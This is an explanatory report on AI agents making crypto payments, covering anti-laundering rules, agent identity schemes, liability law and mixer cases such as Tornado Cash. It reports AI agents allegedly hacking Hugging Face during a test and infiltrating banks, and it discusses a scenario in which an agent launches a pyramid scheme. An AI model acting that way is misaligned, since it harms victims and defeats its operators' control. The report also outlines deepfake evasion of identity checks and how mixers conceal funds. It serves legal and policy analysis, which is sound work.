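Governments filled in the survey themselves, and FATF did not verify their answers. Outside assessors have been harsher, finding as of April 2026 that 43 of 149 countries met or mostly met FATF's standard on preventive measures for crypto businesses, which includes the Travel Rule. The two results are compatible because the standard also covers other duties and assessments can lag behind new laws.

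Enforcement is weaker still. Of the 91 countries with a law, 55 had not issued any findings or taken any supervisory or enforcement action on the Travel Rule. FATF's summary calls this "almost half", but it is 60 per cent. Some of these laws are new, and supervisors may be helping companies to comply before they punish any. But a trader who wanted to avoid giving a name for the agent's wallet could use the agent to look for an exchange in one of those 55 countries.

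### Faked customers and automated launderers

In its 2025 horizon scan, a paper on emerging risks, FATF warns that criminals could use AI agents to run "fully automated laundering pipelines". Such agents might look for weak points in banks' controls, reroute payments to avoid scrutiny and adapt when a bank blocks them. FATF also mentions "autonomous wallets" among the tools that could split funds and move them across borders almost instantly, but it does not explain what makes a wallet autonomous.

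In one of FATF's scenarios, a professional launderer builds agents that gamble, shop and make tiny payments through many accounts, moving the money when the risk is lowest. In another, agents recruit hundreds of people to lend their bank accounts, then pass millions of dollars a month through those accounts. FATF says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases but does not identify which parts. In all the scenarios, a person starts the scheme and uses AI as a tool, so they are not evidence that an agent has decided to launder money by itself.

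The evidence on faked identities is firmer. Authorities in one unnamed country told FATF that criminals had combined details from stolen documents with their own to create "hybrid" identities, then used them to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. In a securities fraud elsewhere, the criminals moved the proceeds into self-custodied wallets and passed the wallet provider's identity check using deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos made with AI. Investigators then struggled to find the real owner. The provider's check went beyond what the law usually requires for self-custodied wallets.

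This weakens every later check that relies on KYC. If the trader in the example does not exist, the exchange has a convincing passport, a valid signature from the wallet and complete Travel Rule data, all for an invented person. FATF recommends stronger "liveness" tests, which try to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera, along with specialist hardware and training. It also reports that some financial intelligence units look for customers who share a device or whose location does not match their profile. Legitimate agents running on a shared server could be flagged on both grounds.

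### Know your agent

An exchange could try to identify the agent as well as the customer. *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto* (Fodouop and Ndiaye, 2025) argues that regulators should first develop ways to identify agents and the people who deploy them. It notes that agents can create other agents, so it may soon be impossible to find the person who started the chain. The hardest part of the proposal is to identify agents and their deployers without giving up the privacy features of blockchains.

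Identity and payment companies use the label "know your agent" for various products, but the term has no legal definition. Typically, an operator passes a KYC check and receives a digital credential for its agent, which a seller can verify when the agent asks to buy something. Visa announced a related system, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests to online shops, and the shop checks the signature against a published key to distinguish the agent from other bots.

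Such a credential proves that a company vouches for the agent's key. If the company did its KYC properly, it knows who the operator is. The credential does not prove that the payment is lawful, that the operator owns the money or that the model behind the key is the one the company examined. It helps only if sellers and exchanges ask for it. A shop that worries about fraud has a reason to ask, but a seller of $3 computing sessions gains little by turning away agents that lack a credential.

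The main privacy objection is that one credential could link an operator's purchases from many sellers. Payments on a blockchain are public, so a seller that learned the operator's name could look up what else the wallet had bought. Supporters can reply that the seller needs only confirmation that a trusted company knows the name, which the company would disclose only to the authorities. The agent could also use a different credential and address for each seller. These measures would protect operators from curious sellers, but the company would still hold a list of names and wallets that hackers or an intrusive government might want.

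### ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registers of agents on Ethereum. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase drafted it in 2025. Each agent's entry in the identity register is a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and how to contact it. A second register collects feedback from the agent's customers, and a third records the results of checks on its work.

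An entry proves that whoever controls the token controls the description. If the entry lists a payment wallet, a signature from that wallet can confirm the link between them. Registration requires no identity document, so the entry does not identify a person. A developer could register 500 agents in an afternoon and have them praise one another, and the proposal warns that fake agents can inflate reputations this way.

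The registers are more useful for judging whether an agent is reliable than for AML checks. An agent with two years of feedback from customers who have their own track records is probably a safer supplier than a newly registered one. An exchange could also treat a long history as weak evidence that a wallet's stated purpose is true. For this to work, operators have to register their agents and keep the same identity, and customers have to leave honest feedback. A launderer would skip the register or start again with a new entry.

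The record threatens privacy because it is public and practically permanent. Competitors could study whom an agent works for and link this to its payments. Defenders can reply that registration is voluntary and requires no name, and that an operator can register separate agents for separate jobs. But the more an operator splits its activity, the less anyone can learn from each agent's history.

### Signed delegation from a verified person

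With signed delegation, a verified person signs a message stating what an agent may do for them. For example, an identity provider checks an investor's passport and signs a credential that links the investor's name to a public key. The investor uses the matching private key to sign a statement that the agent may spend up to $1,000 a day until the end of the year. The agent attaches both documents to a payment and signs it with its own key. By checking the three signatures, the recipient can trace the agent's authority back to a named person. An AP2 mandate records a person's consent to a purchase in a similar way, though the person's identity is only as certain as the check behind their key.

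This could help with the problem Fodouop and Ndiaye describe. If the agent creates a second agent, it can pass on part of its authority, perhaps $50 a day, and sign for that too. The second agent has to present the entire chain, and anyone who checks it can trace it back to the investor. If the investor revokes the authority, every agent further down loses it, provided that recipients check whether it has been revoked.

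The chain proves that someone with the investor's credential authorised the agent's key within certain limits, but not that the money belongs to the investor. A criminal can pay someone with a real passport to sign, just as they can pay someone to open an exchange account. The chain does make this riskier for the signer, because it links their name to a specific agent and a specific limit. Whether the signer would be liable for the agent's payments is a separate legal question.

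Identity providers, wallet companies, sellers, exchanges and others would have to adopt the same format. EU member states must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which may provide part of what is needed because these wallets can hold credentials and sign documents. But the EU designed them for people and businesses, and sellers outside the EU would have no duty to recognise them.

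The privacy objection is strongest here, because the agent gives a real name to every recipient. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The agent could prove that a verified adult had authorised it to spend $1,000 a day without revealing who, and a court could order the identity provider to disclose the name if a crime were discovered. That would protect the investor's identity from sellers and other onlookers, but only as long as the provider kept the information safe and governments did not abuse their access.

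Such a proof would give the authorities more information than they have now about a payment to a seller's own wallet, for which the law usually requires no name. The proof would not be enough for the €1,500 transfer, because the EU requires the exchange to obtain the originator's name.

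## Who is legally responsible for an agent's payments

AI systems have no legal personality under US law, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law that PYMNTS reports. An agent therefore cannot owe debts or pay damages, so a person or company must be responsible for every debt and penalty its payments create. Identifying the people behind the agent's wallet does not settle which of them is responsible.

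In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

### Who might have to answer

Suppose the agent with $40,000 sends $5,000 to a wallet that belongs to criminals. At least six people or companies may have had some part in the payment.

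| | Connection to the payment | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Set the goal and permissions, and could have stopped the agent | Never ordered or foresaw the payment |
| User | Gave the agent the task that led to the payment | Asked for something lawful |
| Funder | Supplied the money and takes the profit | Had no say in how the agent worked |
| Developer | Wrote the program that made the payment | Sold a general tool and did not set the goal |
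| Model provider | Ran the model that chose the payment | Serves millions of customers and cannot see the wallet |
| Wallet provider | Signed the payment or passed it on | Could not tell what it was for |

An operator that trades its own money through an agent is also the agent's user and funder, and sometimes its developer. If an investor, a developer and a trader share one agent, each can blame the others for the agent's payments.

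TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* suggests deciding who is responsible by looking at who had control, who had knowledge and who benefited. TRM, which sells software for tracing crypto, expects whoever authorises and deploys an agent to bear the main responsibility in most cases. This prediction has no legal force, but it is plausible because the operator can set spending limits and switch the agent off.

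Developers and model providers are harder to hold legally responsible for an agent's payments. US prosecutors have charged the developers of the crypto mixers Tornado Cash and Samourai, but those developers wrote software for moving money, whereas a language model has many other uses.

Two American states are testing how far an AI company is legally responsible for what its agents do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 because the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money people lost. OpenAI replied that it had notified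 the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

Arizona has gone further and opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents, according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). In the California case, OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so a judgment against it would do little to settle whether a model provider is liable when its customer runs the agent.

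In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. But the rules compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss, so they probably won't help someone whose money an agent sent to the wrong address.

### Contracts that no person has read

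The law is clearest on contracts. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* calls the legal basis for electronic transactions well established and reports that every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, since 1999. In the Massachusetts version, *Section 14* allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the operator's agent orders an hour of computing from a seller's agent, the operator owes the $3 even though no person saw the order.

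The act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool. In their view, the human intention that a contract needs comes from the decision to program and use the machine. They also foresaw software that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, in force since October 2000, a contract does not lose its effect merely because an electronic agent made it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An operator therefore cannot refuse to pay just because a machine placed the order. It can still argue that the order was not its own, for example because an intruder had taken over the agent's control panel, as apparently happened to AIXBT.

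An electronic agent is not an agent in the older legal sense of a person who acts for another, such as an employee or a broker. American courts often consult a summary of agency law called the *Restatement*, which treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Fodouop and Ndiaye warn against simply extending agency law to AI. They point out that software does not respond to pay, reputation or the fear of jail as an employee does, and that AI agents may act on a scale that people cannot review. These are good reasons to doubt that the law can deter an agent, but weaker reasons to release the operator from responsibility, since the operator does respond to such incentives.

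Mistakes are more difficult, because a court may have to ask what somebody believed about a deal that a machine made. In 2017, a fault at the crypto exchange Quoine caused trading programs to trade ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the market maker B2C2, which had profited from them, sued. Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2 in 2020. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited the mistake, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and expected, because the programs followed fixed rules. A language-model agent can make an offer that its programmer never considered, so the programmer's beliefs would reveal much less about the deal.

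### Sanctions and payments made in ignorance

Someone can break US sanctions without knowing it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. Americans must block any property of a listed person that they come to hold, and report it to OFAC. They also may not deal, directly or indirectly, with people in countries under comprehensive sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm Cahill, sets out how US sanctions apply to agents.

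Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) explains that OFAC applies strict liability, so it can impose a civil penalty even on someone who had no reason to know of the violation. If an American operator's agent buys $3 of computing from a seller in Tehran, the operator may owe a penalty even if neither had information showing where the seller was. In 2025, the maximum penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher.

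OFAC rarely seeks a penalty near the maximum for an honest mistake. According to Pearl Cohen's *OFAC Guidance Best Compliance Practices for Virtual Currency Industry*, it doesn't require companies to have a compliance programme but considers one when deciding how to respond to a violation. Screening an agent's payments against the sanctions list could therefore reduce the operator's penalty, but the operator would remain liable for any prohibited payment that got through. Cahill (2026) expects enforcers to focus on who authorised and controlled the agent.

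A wallet provider can also be strictly liable for sanctions violations. BitGo, a Californian provider of non-custodial wallet services, paid $98,830 to settle 183 apparent sanctions violations, or about $540 each. Capco's *OFAC Sanctions Guidance For Virtual Currency Companies* groups this with other cases in which crypto companies had information relevant to sanctions and failed to use it. AML rules may not require a wallet company that shares control of an agent's key to identify the operator, but the BitGo case suggests that the company can still owe a sanctions penalty if its own records showed that the user was in Iran.

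In criminal cases, however, the US government must typically prove a wilful or knowing violation, according to Chambers. So the operator who unknowingly bought computing in Tehran should not go to prison, though they might still have to pay a penalty.

### What a laundering prosecution must prove

Convicting someone of money laundering requires proof of what they knew, suspected or intended. Under the main US statute, prosecutors must show that the money came from a serious crime and that the defendant knew it came from some kind of crime. They must also show that the defendant either meant to promote crime or knew the transaction was designed to hide something about the money, such as its source or owner. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In Britain, it can be enough that the defendant suspected the money came from crime.

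Suppose an agent splits $30,000 of stolen stablecoins among 50 wallets and sends the pieces to three exchanges. If the operator knew of the theft and told the agent to hide the money, the operator is guilty of laundering, even though software chose the addresses. If the operator thought the money was legitimate and asked only for the lowest fees, there is no laundering offence. The payments could look identical on the ledger in both cases, so the prosecution would need the operator's instructions to tell them apart.

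American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness, so an operator who avoids finding out about an agent's illegal payments can still be held to have known about them. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that courts also follow in criminal trials, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An operator who hears from an exchange that the agent's deposits look stolen, and then switches off all further alerts, probably meets both conditions. Carelessness, such as never setting up alerts because it seemed like too much work, is not enough.

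TRM argues that missing safeguards, such as spending caps or logs, may signal negligence, recklessness or wilful blindness, depending on the facts. Of these, only wilful blindness can replace knowledge in a laundering case, so a missing spending cap would prove little by itself. The law is harder to apply to an operator who has vague doubts and doesn't read the logs because it is convenient not to know. Such operators may be common, since Marino and Juels cite research that even well-meaning people are more inclined to behave unethically when they act through an agent.

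### A pyramid scheme that nobody ordered

Marino and Juels describe a scenario in which these rules lead to different answers. An operator tells an agent to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme through a smart contract.

Suppose 300 people pay in $1,000 each. The contract pays $3,000 to each of the first 60, and the other 240 lose everything. Half of the $240,000 they lost went to the early participants as profit, and the other $120,000 is in the agent's wallet. The operator has not checked on the agent for a month.

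Under contract law, the operator is probably the other party to all 300 deals, because it deployed the agent. The participants could ask a court to undo the deals on the ground that the agent misled them. Even if the operator had no contract with them, a court could order it to return the $120,000, since even an innocent person generally cannot keep money obtained by deceiving others. If an investor had funded the agent and already received the profit, the participants could claim that money from the investor.

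The remaining $120,000 is harder to recover. A court-appointed receiver might reclaim the early participants' profits. The victims could also sue the operator for negligence, but American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence that caused only financial loss. Securities law may offer a better route, because if a place in the scheme counts as a security, buyers can generally demand their money back from whoever sold it unregistered, without proving that the seller knew of any deception.

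Claims against the others are weaker. The developer and the model provider might face a negligence claim if they knew the agent tended to launch scams and sold it anyway. A wallet provider that only relayed the payments would probably owe nothing. Sanctions matter only if a participant was on a sanctions list or lived in a country such as Iran. An American operator could then owe a civil penalty for that person's payments.

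Under the ordinary elements of fraud and money laundering, the operator could owe $120,000 or more without anyone being guilty of either offence. Prosecutors usually charge online scams as wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud. The operator had no such intent, and the agent cannot have one in the legal sense. Money laundering requires the proceeds of a crime, and if nobody committed fraud, the $120,000 may not be criminal proceeds. The agent could then pass it through 50 wallets without anyone committing the US laundering offence. No court has ruled on such a case, and prosecutors would look for another offence that requires less proof of intent.

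This lasts only while the operator doesn't know about the scheme. If a victim writes to the operator on day 31 to explain it and the operator leaves the agent running, prosecutors can argue that the operator intended to defraud everyone who joined from then on. Hiding the money those people put in could be ordinary money laundering.

Fodouop and Ndiaye worry that a more cynical operator could get an agent to commit fraud without asking for it, then deny any intent and blame the agent. For example, the operator might include news reports of successful scams in the agent's training data and then tell it to "maximize profits". A jury could infer intent from the choice of training data, but only if investigators obtained the data. By contrast, when US prosecutors charged four founders of the $340 million Forsage scheme in 2023, they alleged that the founders had written and promoted its smart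 contracts themselves, so prosecutors could try to prove the founders' intent.

Marino and Juels give a bleaker reason why the victims may go without redress: nobody may be able to identify the operator. Even a perfect liability rule would not help the victims if the operator can't be found.

### Companies without human members

An operator can limit what it owes by putting the wallet in a company, which is ordinary and usually lawful. Suppose a limited liability company (LLC) owned the wallet in the pyramid scheme, and the agent had since lost the $120,000 in bad trades. The company would have its original $40,000 left to meet claims of $240,000, so each of the 240 victims would get about $167. The victims could reach the owner's other property only in special cases, such as when the owner had used the company to commit fraud or mixed its money with their own. People who run a project without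 forming a company take a greater risk, as shown by the judgment against Ooki DAO, an online group behind a trading service.

A company can also be guilty of a crime, but US courts normally require that an employee or other human agent committed the crime at work and partly for the company's benefit. If software made all the decisions, there may be no such person.

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could run a company with no human members. A founder would set up an LLC as its only member, adopt an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions, transfer the wallet to the company and resign. The program would not be a legal person, but it would direct a company that is one and could own money, make contracts and sue. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in 2018 that such entities were possible and warned that criminals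 would find them useful, because a company run by a program can't be jailed or deterred by fear of punishment.

One objection is that legislators did not intend company law to allow this. The model LLC statute that many states follow dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern thinks a founder could draft the agreement to avoid that rule, and supporters have also suggested having two companies own each other. A judge might well refuse to read a statute for human businesses in this way.

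The company would also need somebody to pay its annual fees and receive legal papers for it, and the state can dissolve it if nobody does. US banks must identify a human who manages each company that opens an account, and a company without a human manager could not meet this requirement. It could still hold crypto in its own wallet.

A launderer would find an ordinary LLC with a stranger's name on the papers simpler to use than a memberless company. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. A memberless company may leave victims slightly better off than a wallet with no legal owner they can find, because they could sue the company and a court could order it to hand over its property.

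### Default liability and registration

Legislators could make the operator pay for any harm its agent causes, even if the operator was not careless. The 240 victims of the pyramid scheme could then claim their full $240,000 without proving what the operator should have foreseen. The advantage is that the person who chose the agent's goal and limits bears the loss. The European Parliament proposed such a rule in 2020 for high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €1 million for damage to property and some financial losses. The European Commission instead drafted a milder directive, which it withdrew in 2025.

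The main objection is that the rule is unfair to operators who took every sensible precaution. A shopkeeper whose agent defrauds people because of a hidden flaw in the model may have had no way to prevent it, while the model provider could have tested for the flaw. The rule could have the operator pay first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, but that would not help if the model provider's contract excluded such claims.

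Fodouop and Ndiaye prefer to start with registration. A developer who creates an agent on a platform such as Coinbase's would tell a financial regulator the agent's purpose, abilities and wallet address, along with the developer's own wallet address. The people responsible would stay on the register even if the agent later ran independently of them. A platform could be held liable for harm its agents caused only if it had not made sure they were registered.

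This would give companies a strong reason to cooperate, and it would put a person on record before anything went wrong. But registration doesn't settle whether that person is liable. Fodouop and Ndiaye concede that people can also create agents with open-source software, in which case there may be no platform to hold responsible.

### Insurance, bonds and records

A liable operator may still be unable to pay. Compulsory insurance would help, as would requiring the operator to deposit a bond in advance to compensate possible victims. A $50,000 bond would more than cover a mistaken payment from a $40,000 wallet, but little more than a fifth of the losses in the pyramid scheme. Small operators who use agents to buy a few dollars of computing couldn't afford a much larger bond.

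Insurers could set premiums by risk and require spending caps, as they require sprinklers in warehouses. But they have little data on how often agents cause losses, so early premiums would be partly guesswork. Insurance normally excludes deliberate crimes by the policyholder, so an insurer, like a prosecutor, would have reason to ask what the operator intended.

Good records would help answer that question. TRM expects investigators to examine whether an operator kept logs that record why the agent made each payment. In the pyramid scheme, a dated instruction to grow the holdings "by lawful means" would support the operator's innocence, while "don't tell me how you do it" would suggest wilful blindness. The logs might also show whether and when the agent reported the scheme to the operator.

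The agent's own account of its reasoning deserves less trust than the instructions it received, as Lobstar Wilde's doubtful explanation of its mistaken gift suggests. An operator can also edit the logs. Publishing a hash of each day's log on a blockchain would expose later changes, but not anything left out from the start. A launderer would keep no records, so a duty to keep them needs a consequence for breaking it. The directive that the Commission withdrew would have let courts presume a company was at fault if it refused to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system.

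### Whether existing law is enough

TRM argues that an agent changes the evidence in a fraud or laundering case but not the offence. Investigators look for the person who deployed the agent, kept control of it or took the profits, rather than the person who carried out the transaction. Securities firms already have to monitor their trading algorithms and be able to stop them. The incidents so far give TRM's view some support, because most of the agents had a known operator.

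Fodouop and Ndiaye doubt that this is enough. They point out that a chain of agents is hard to trace back to a person, and that fraud law depends on intent, which may not exist anywhere in the chain. The objection about intent seems stronger. If an employee devises a fraud without the employer's knowledge, the employer may be innocent, but the employee can go to prison. If an agent does the same, there is no employee to punish.

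Existing contract and sanctions law already works reasonably well against an operator who can be found and can pay. The gap in criminal liability is limited, because it closes once the operator learns what is happening or deliberately avoids learning it. The gap would matter more if operators commonly left agents alone for months, as some wallet companies encourage them to do.

Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud could be adapted to fill the gap without attributing intent to software. Under this offence, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The offence depends on a fraud by a person, so it would not cover the pyramid scheme, and it does not apply to small operators. If Parliament extended it to cover agents' conduct and small operators, the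 operator would have to show what it had done to keep the agent from cheating people. Leaving the agent unchecked for a month would then count against the operator, whereas under present fraud law it is part of the defence.

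## Mixers and the liability of people who write the software

Hardly any case law addresses whether someone who writes an AI agent is liable for its payments, but a good deal addresses the liability of people who wrote or ran mixers. A mixer pools many users' crypto so that deposits and withdrawals are hard to match. Some mixers are businesses that hold their customers' coins. Others are smart contracts that pay out without anyone's approval, so they resemble an AI agent that makes payments on its own.

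### Custodial mixers

Blender.io, which opened in 2017, mixed bitcoin. A customer sent coins to an address that Blender controlled and named another address for the payout. Blender kept a fee and paid the rest with other customers' coins. If ten customers each deposited 1 bitcoin, the ledger would show ten payments going in and ten slightly smaller ones coming out, with nothing to connect each deposit to its payout. But Blender had to know which payout belonged to whom, so the police could undo the mixing if they obtained its records. Customers also had to trust Blender not to keep their coins.

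Blender became the first mixer under US sanctions in May 2022. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Issues First-Ever Sanctions on a Virtual Currency Mixer*, Blender had helped transfer more than $500 million in bitcoin. This included $20.5 million of the nearly $620 million that North Korean hackers known as the Lazarus Group had stolen that March from a project linked to the online game Axie Infinity.

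The law on such a business is fairly settled. FinCEN treats it as a money transmitter, and in 2020 imposed a $60 million penalty on the owner of another mixer. Proving who ran the service can be harder. Roman Sterlingov denied operating the mixer Bitcoin Fog, but a jury convicted him in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

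### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash replaces the operator with smart contracts on Ethereum. A group of developers that included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev uploaded it in 2019. Each of its pools accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 100 ether, because an observer could easily match deposits and withdrawals of unusual amounts. The depositor gets what is effectively a password for withdrawing the same sum to a different address. This description comes from *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court's opinion on the sanctions against Tornado Cash.

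The password never appears on the ledger. In outline, the depositor's software picks two random numbers, *n* and *s*, and publishes only a hash of both, *C* = *H*(*n*, *s*), with the deposit. To withdraw, the software publishes *H*(*n*) and a zero-knowledge proof that it knows numbers that produce one of the *C* values on the contract's list, without revealing which one. The contract records *H*(*n*) and rejects it if it appears again, so nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice. An observer who doesn't know the two numbers cannot match *H*(*n*) to its *C*.

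How much this conceals depends on how many people use the pool. If only one person has deposited 100 ether, the withdrawal must be theirs. With five depositors, a blind guess is right one time in five, and with thousands it is almost always wrong. Investigators can often do better by looking at the timing of transactions and users' habits. The ledger still shows that the money came out of Tornado Cash, so an exchange can refuse it for that reason alone.

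At first, the developers could change the pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up that power in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", which had more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 contracts, including the pools, can now never be changed or removed, and nobody can stop a customer from using them.

Other parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed. One contract keeps a register of relayers, third parties who submit users' withdrawals for a fee. Another lets holders of the TORN token vote on some features, which makes them a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that governs a project through a blockchain. Most TORN holders have never registered to vote, and no vote can change the pools. The project also had an ordinary website that let people use the contracts without writing their own software.

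Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin app, mixed coins by using a server to bring several users together. Their wallets signed one joint transaction that paid equal amounts to new addresses. The users kept their keys throughout, but the mixing depended on the server.

| | Blender.io | Tornado Cash | Samourai Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could move the coins during mixing | The operator | Only someone with the depositor's password | Only the users, each signing for their own coins |
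| Who could refuse a customer | The operator | Nobody at the pools, though the website and relayers could | Whoever ran the server |
| What would still work if the founders quit | Nothing | The pools | The app, but not its mixing server |
| Who earned money from it | The operator | Relayers, some TORN holders and the founders | The founders |

### The sanctions of August 2022

OFAC, the US sanctions office, listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the amount laundered there since 2019 at more than $7 billion, but that figure is probably closer to the total that had passed through the mixer. The three thefts listed in the announcement account for about $559 million, and prosecutors later put the criminal proceeds at more than $1 billion. Willett cites an estimate that nearly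 a quarter of the money sent to all mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering, which would also mean that most of it was lawful.

Americans could no longer use the mixer without a licence from OFAC. The website went offline, the code-hosting site GitHub removed the project's code, and Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at Tornado Cash addresses, but the pools kept working. In November 2022 OFAC replaced its first listing with a longer one, which named 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an organisation run through its DAO.

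Willett mentions that the sanctions on Tornado Cash could make people liable without their knowledge or consent, even if they had never used the mixer. Nobody can refuse a transfer on Ethereum, and pranksters sent small sums from Tornado Cash to celebrities' public addresses, so the celebrities technically held money from a sanctioned source. An agent with a well-known address could also have received such a payment, and its operator would have been responsible for reporting it.

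The sanctions sharply reduced use of the mixer but did not end it. The analytics company Chainalysis estimated that deposits fell by 68 per cent in the first 30 days. They rose again in 2024, while the sanctions were still in force, though dollar totals are hard to compare between years because the price of ether changed so much. Criminals kept using the mixer throughout. In May 2023 a hacker who had taken over the DAO's voting passed about $900,000 of the proceeds through Tornado Cash itself. In October 2026, a year and a half after the sanctions ended, the thieves who robbed the crypto exchange Binance of $6.3 billion had received funding through it.

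Sanctions like these mostly deter people who want to obey the law. Losing those users may raise the criminal share of the remaining deposits, but it also leaves fewer deposits among which a thief can hide stolen funds, so the listing may have done some good even against people who ignored it.

### Whether unchangeable code is anyone's property

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury. One had donated to Ukraine through it because he feared Russian hackers would trace the donation, and another started using it after someone linked his crypto activity to his home address. They lost in a Texas district court in 2023 but won on appeal in November 2024.

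The case depended on the meaning of "property". The main US sanctions statute, from 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett reasons that property is something a person can own, and that ownership includes at least some control, above all the ability to keep others out. Because nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, the pools were not property, and OFAC had no power to block them.

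The Treasury replied that OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services of any nature. The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools deals only with software. The district judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin. Willett rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The court also thought that services involved human effort, and that the pools were tools somebody could use to provide a service.

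The argument about services is the weakest part of the opinion. A car wash provides a service even when no employee is there. But a car wash has an owner, so the court could have reached the same result from ownership alone. The Treasury's best point was that Tornado Cash made money for the people behind it. The court answered that the fees came from the changeable relayer register, not from the pools. That is true of the code but less convincing economically, because nobody would have paid a relayer without the pools.

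The judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could list, or whether it had an interest in the pools. Their ruling also did not protect contracts that somebody can still change. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's analysis, notes that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so the ruling would probably not help them. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving such technology outside OFAC's reach and left changing the statute to Congress.

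OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025. The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) told the district court that the case was now moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the users argued that OFAC could not escape a judgment this way. They worried that OFAC, having removed the name voluntarily, might put it back. In April the judge ruled for them and barred the government from enforcing the listing.

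The removal covered the website and the contracts but left Semenov on the list, as the lobby group DeFi Education Fund noted in *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) had sanctioned him personally, saying that he kept helping to run the service and took no meaningful steps against laundering after several large thefts. The reasoning about ownerless code did not apply to him because he is a person with property.

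### The Dutch case against Alexey Pertsev

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in Amsterdam two days after the US sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed, and in February 2025 another court released him under electronic monitoring while he prepared his case.

Pertsev argued that the software ran by itself and that he could not stop criminals from using it. The judges replied that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it, so they were responsible for its automatic operation. They added that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do it. Dutch law also helped the prosecutors, because a defendant can be guilty of laundering if he knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the money came from crime.

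The lack of control over the pools therefore helped the users in the American case and hurt Pertsev in the Dutch one. The results are compatible because the American judges asked whether anyone owned the contracts in 2022, while the Dutch judges asked who was to blame for creating contracts that no one could control.

### Roman Storm's trial

American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Only Storm has stood trial. After a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted him in August 2025 on the money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two.

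*Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the prosecution's account. Prosecutors say that Storm and his partners created the core features, paid for essential infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits, and that they knew criminals were using it. In particular, they say Storm went on transmitting money from the Axie Infinity theft after the FBI had publicly blamed North Korea for it. By using the word "transmitting", prosecutors assume the answer to the main legal dispute, which is whether Storm transmitted coins that went through pools he could no longer control. The verdict does not show that the jury accepted every detail of this account.

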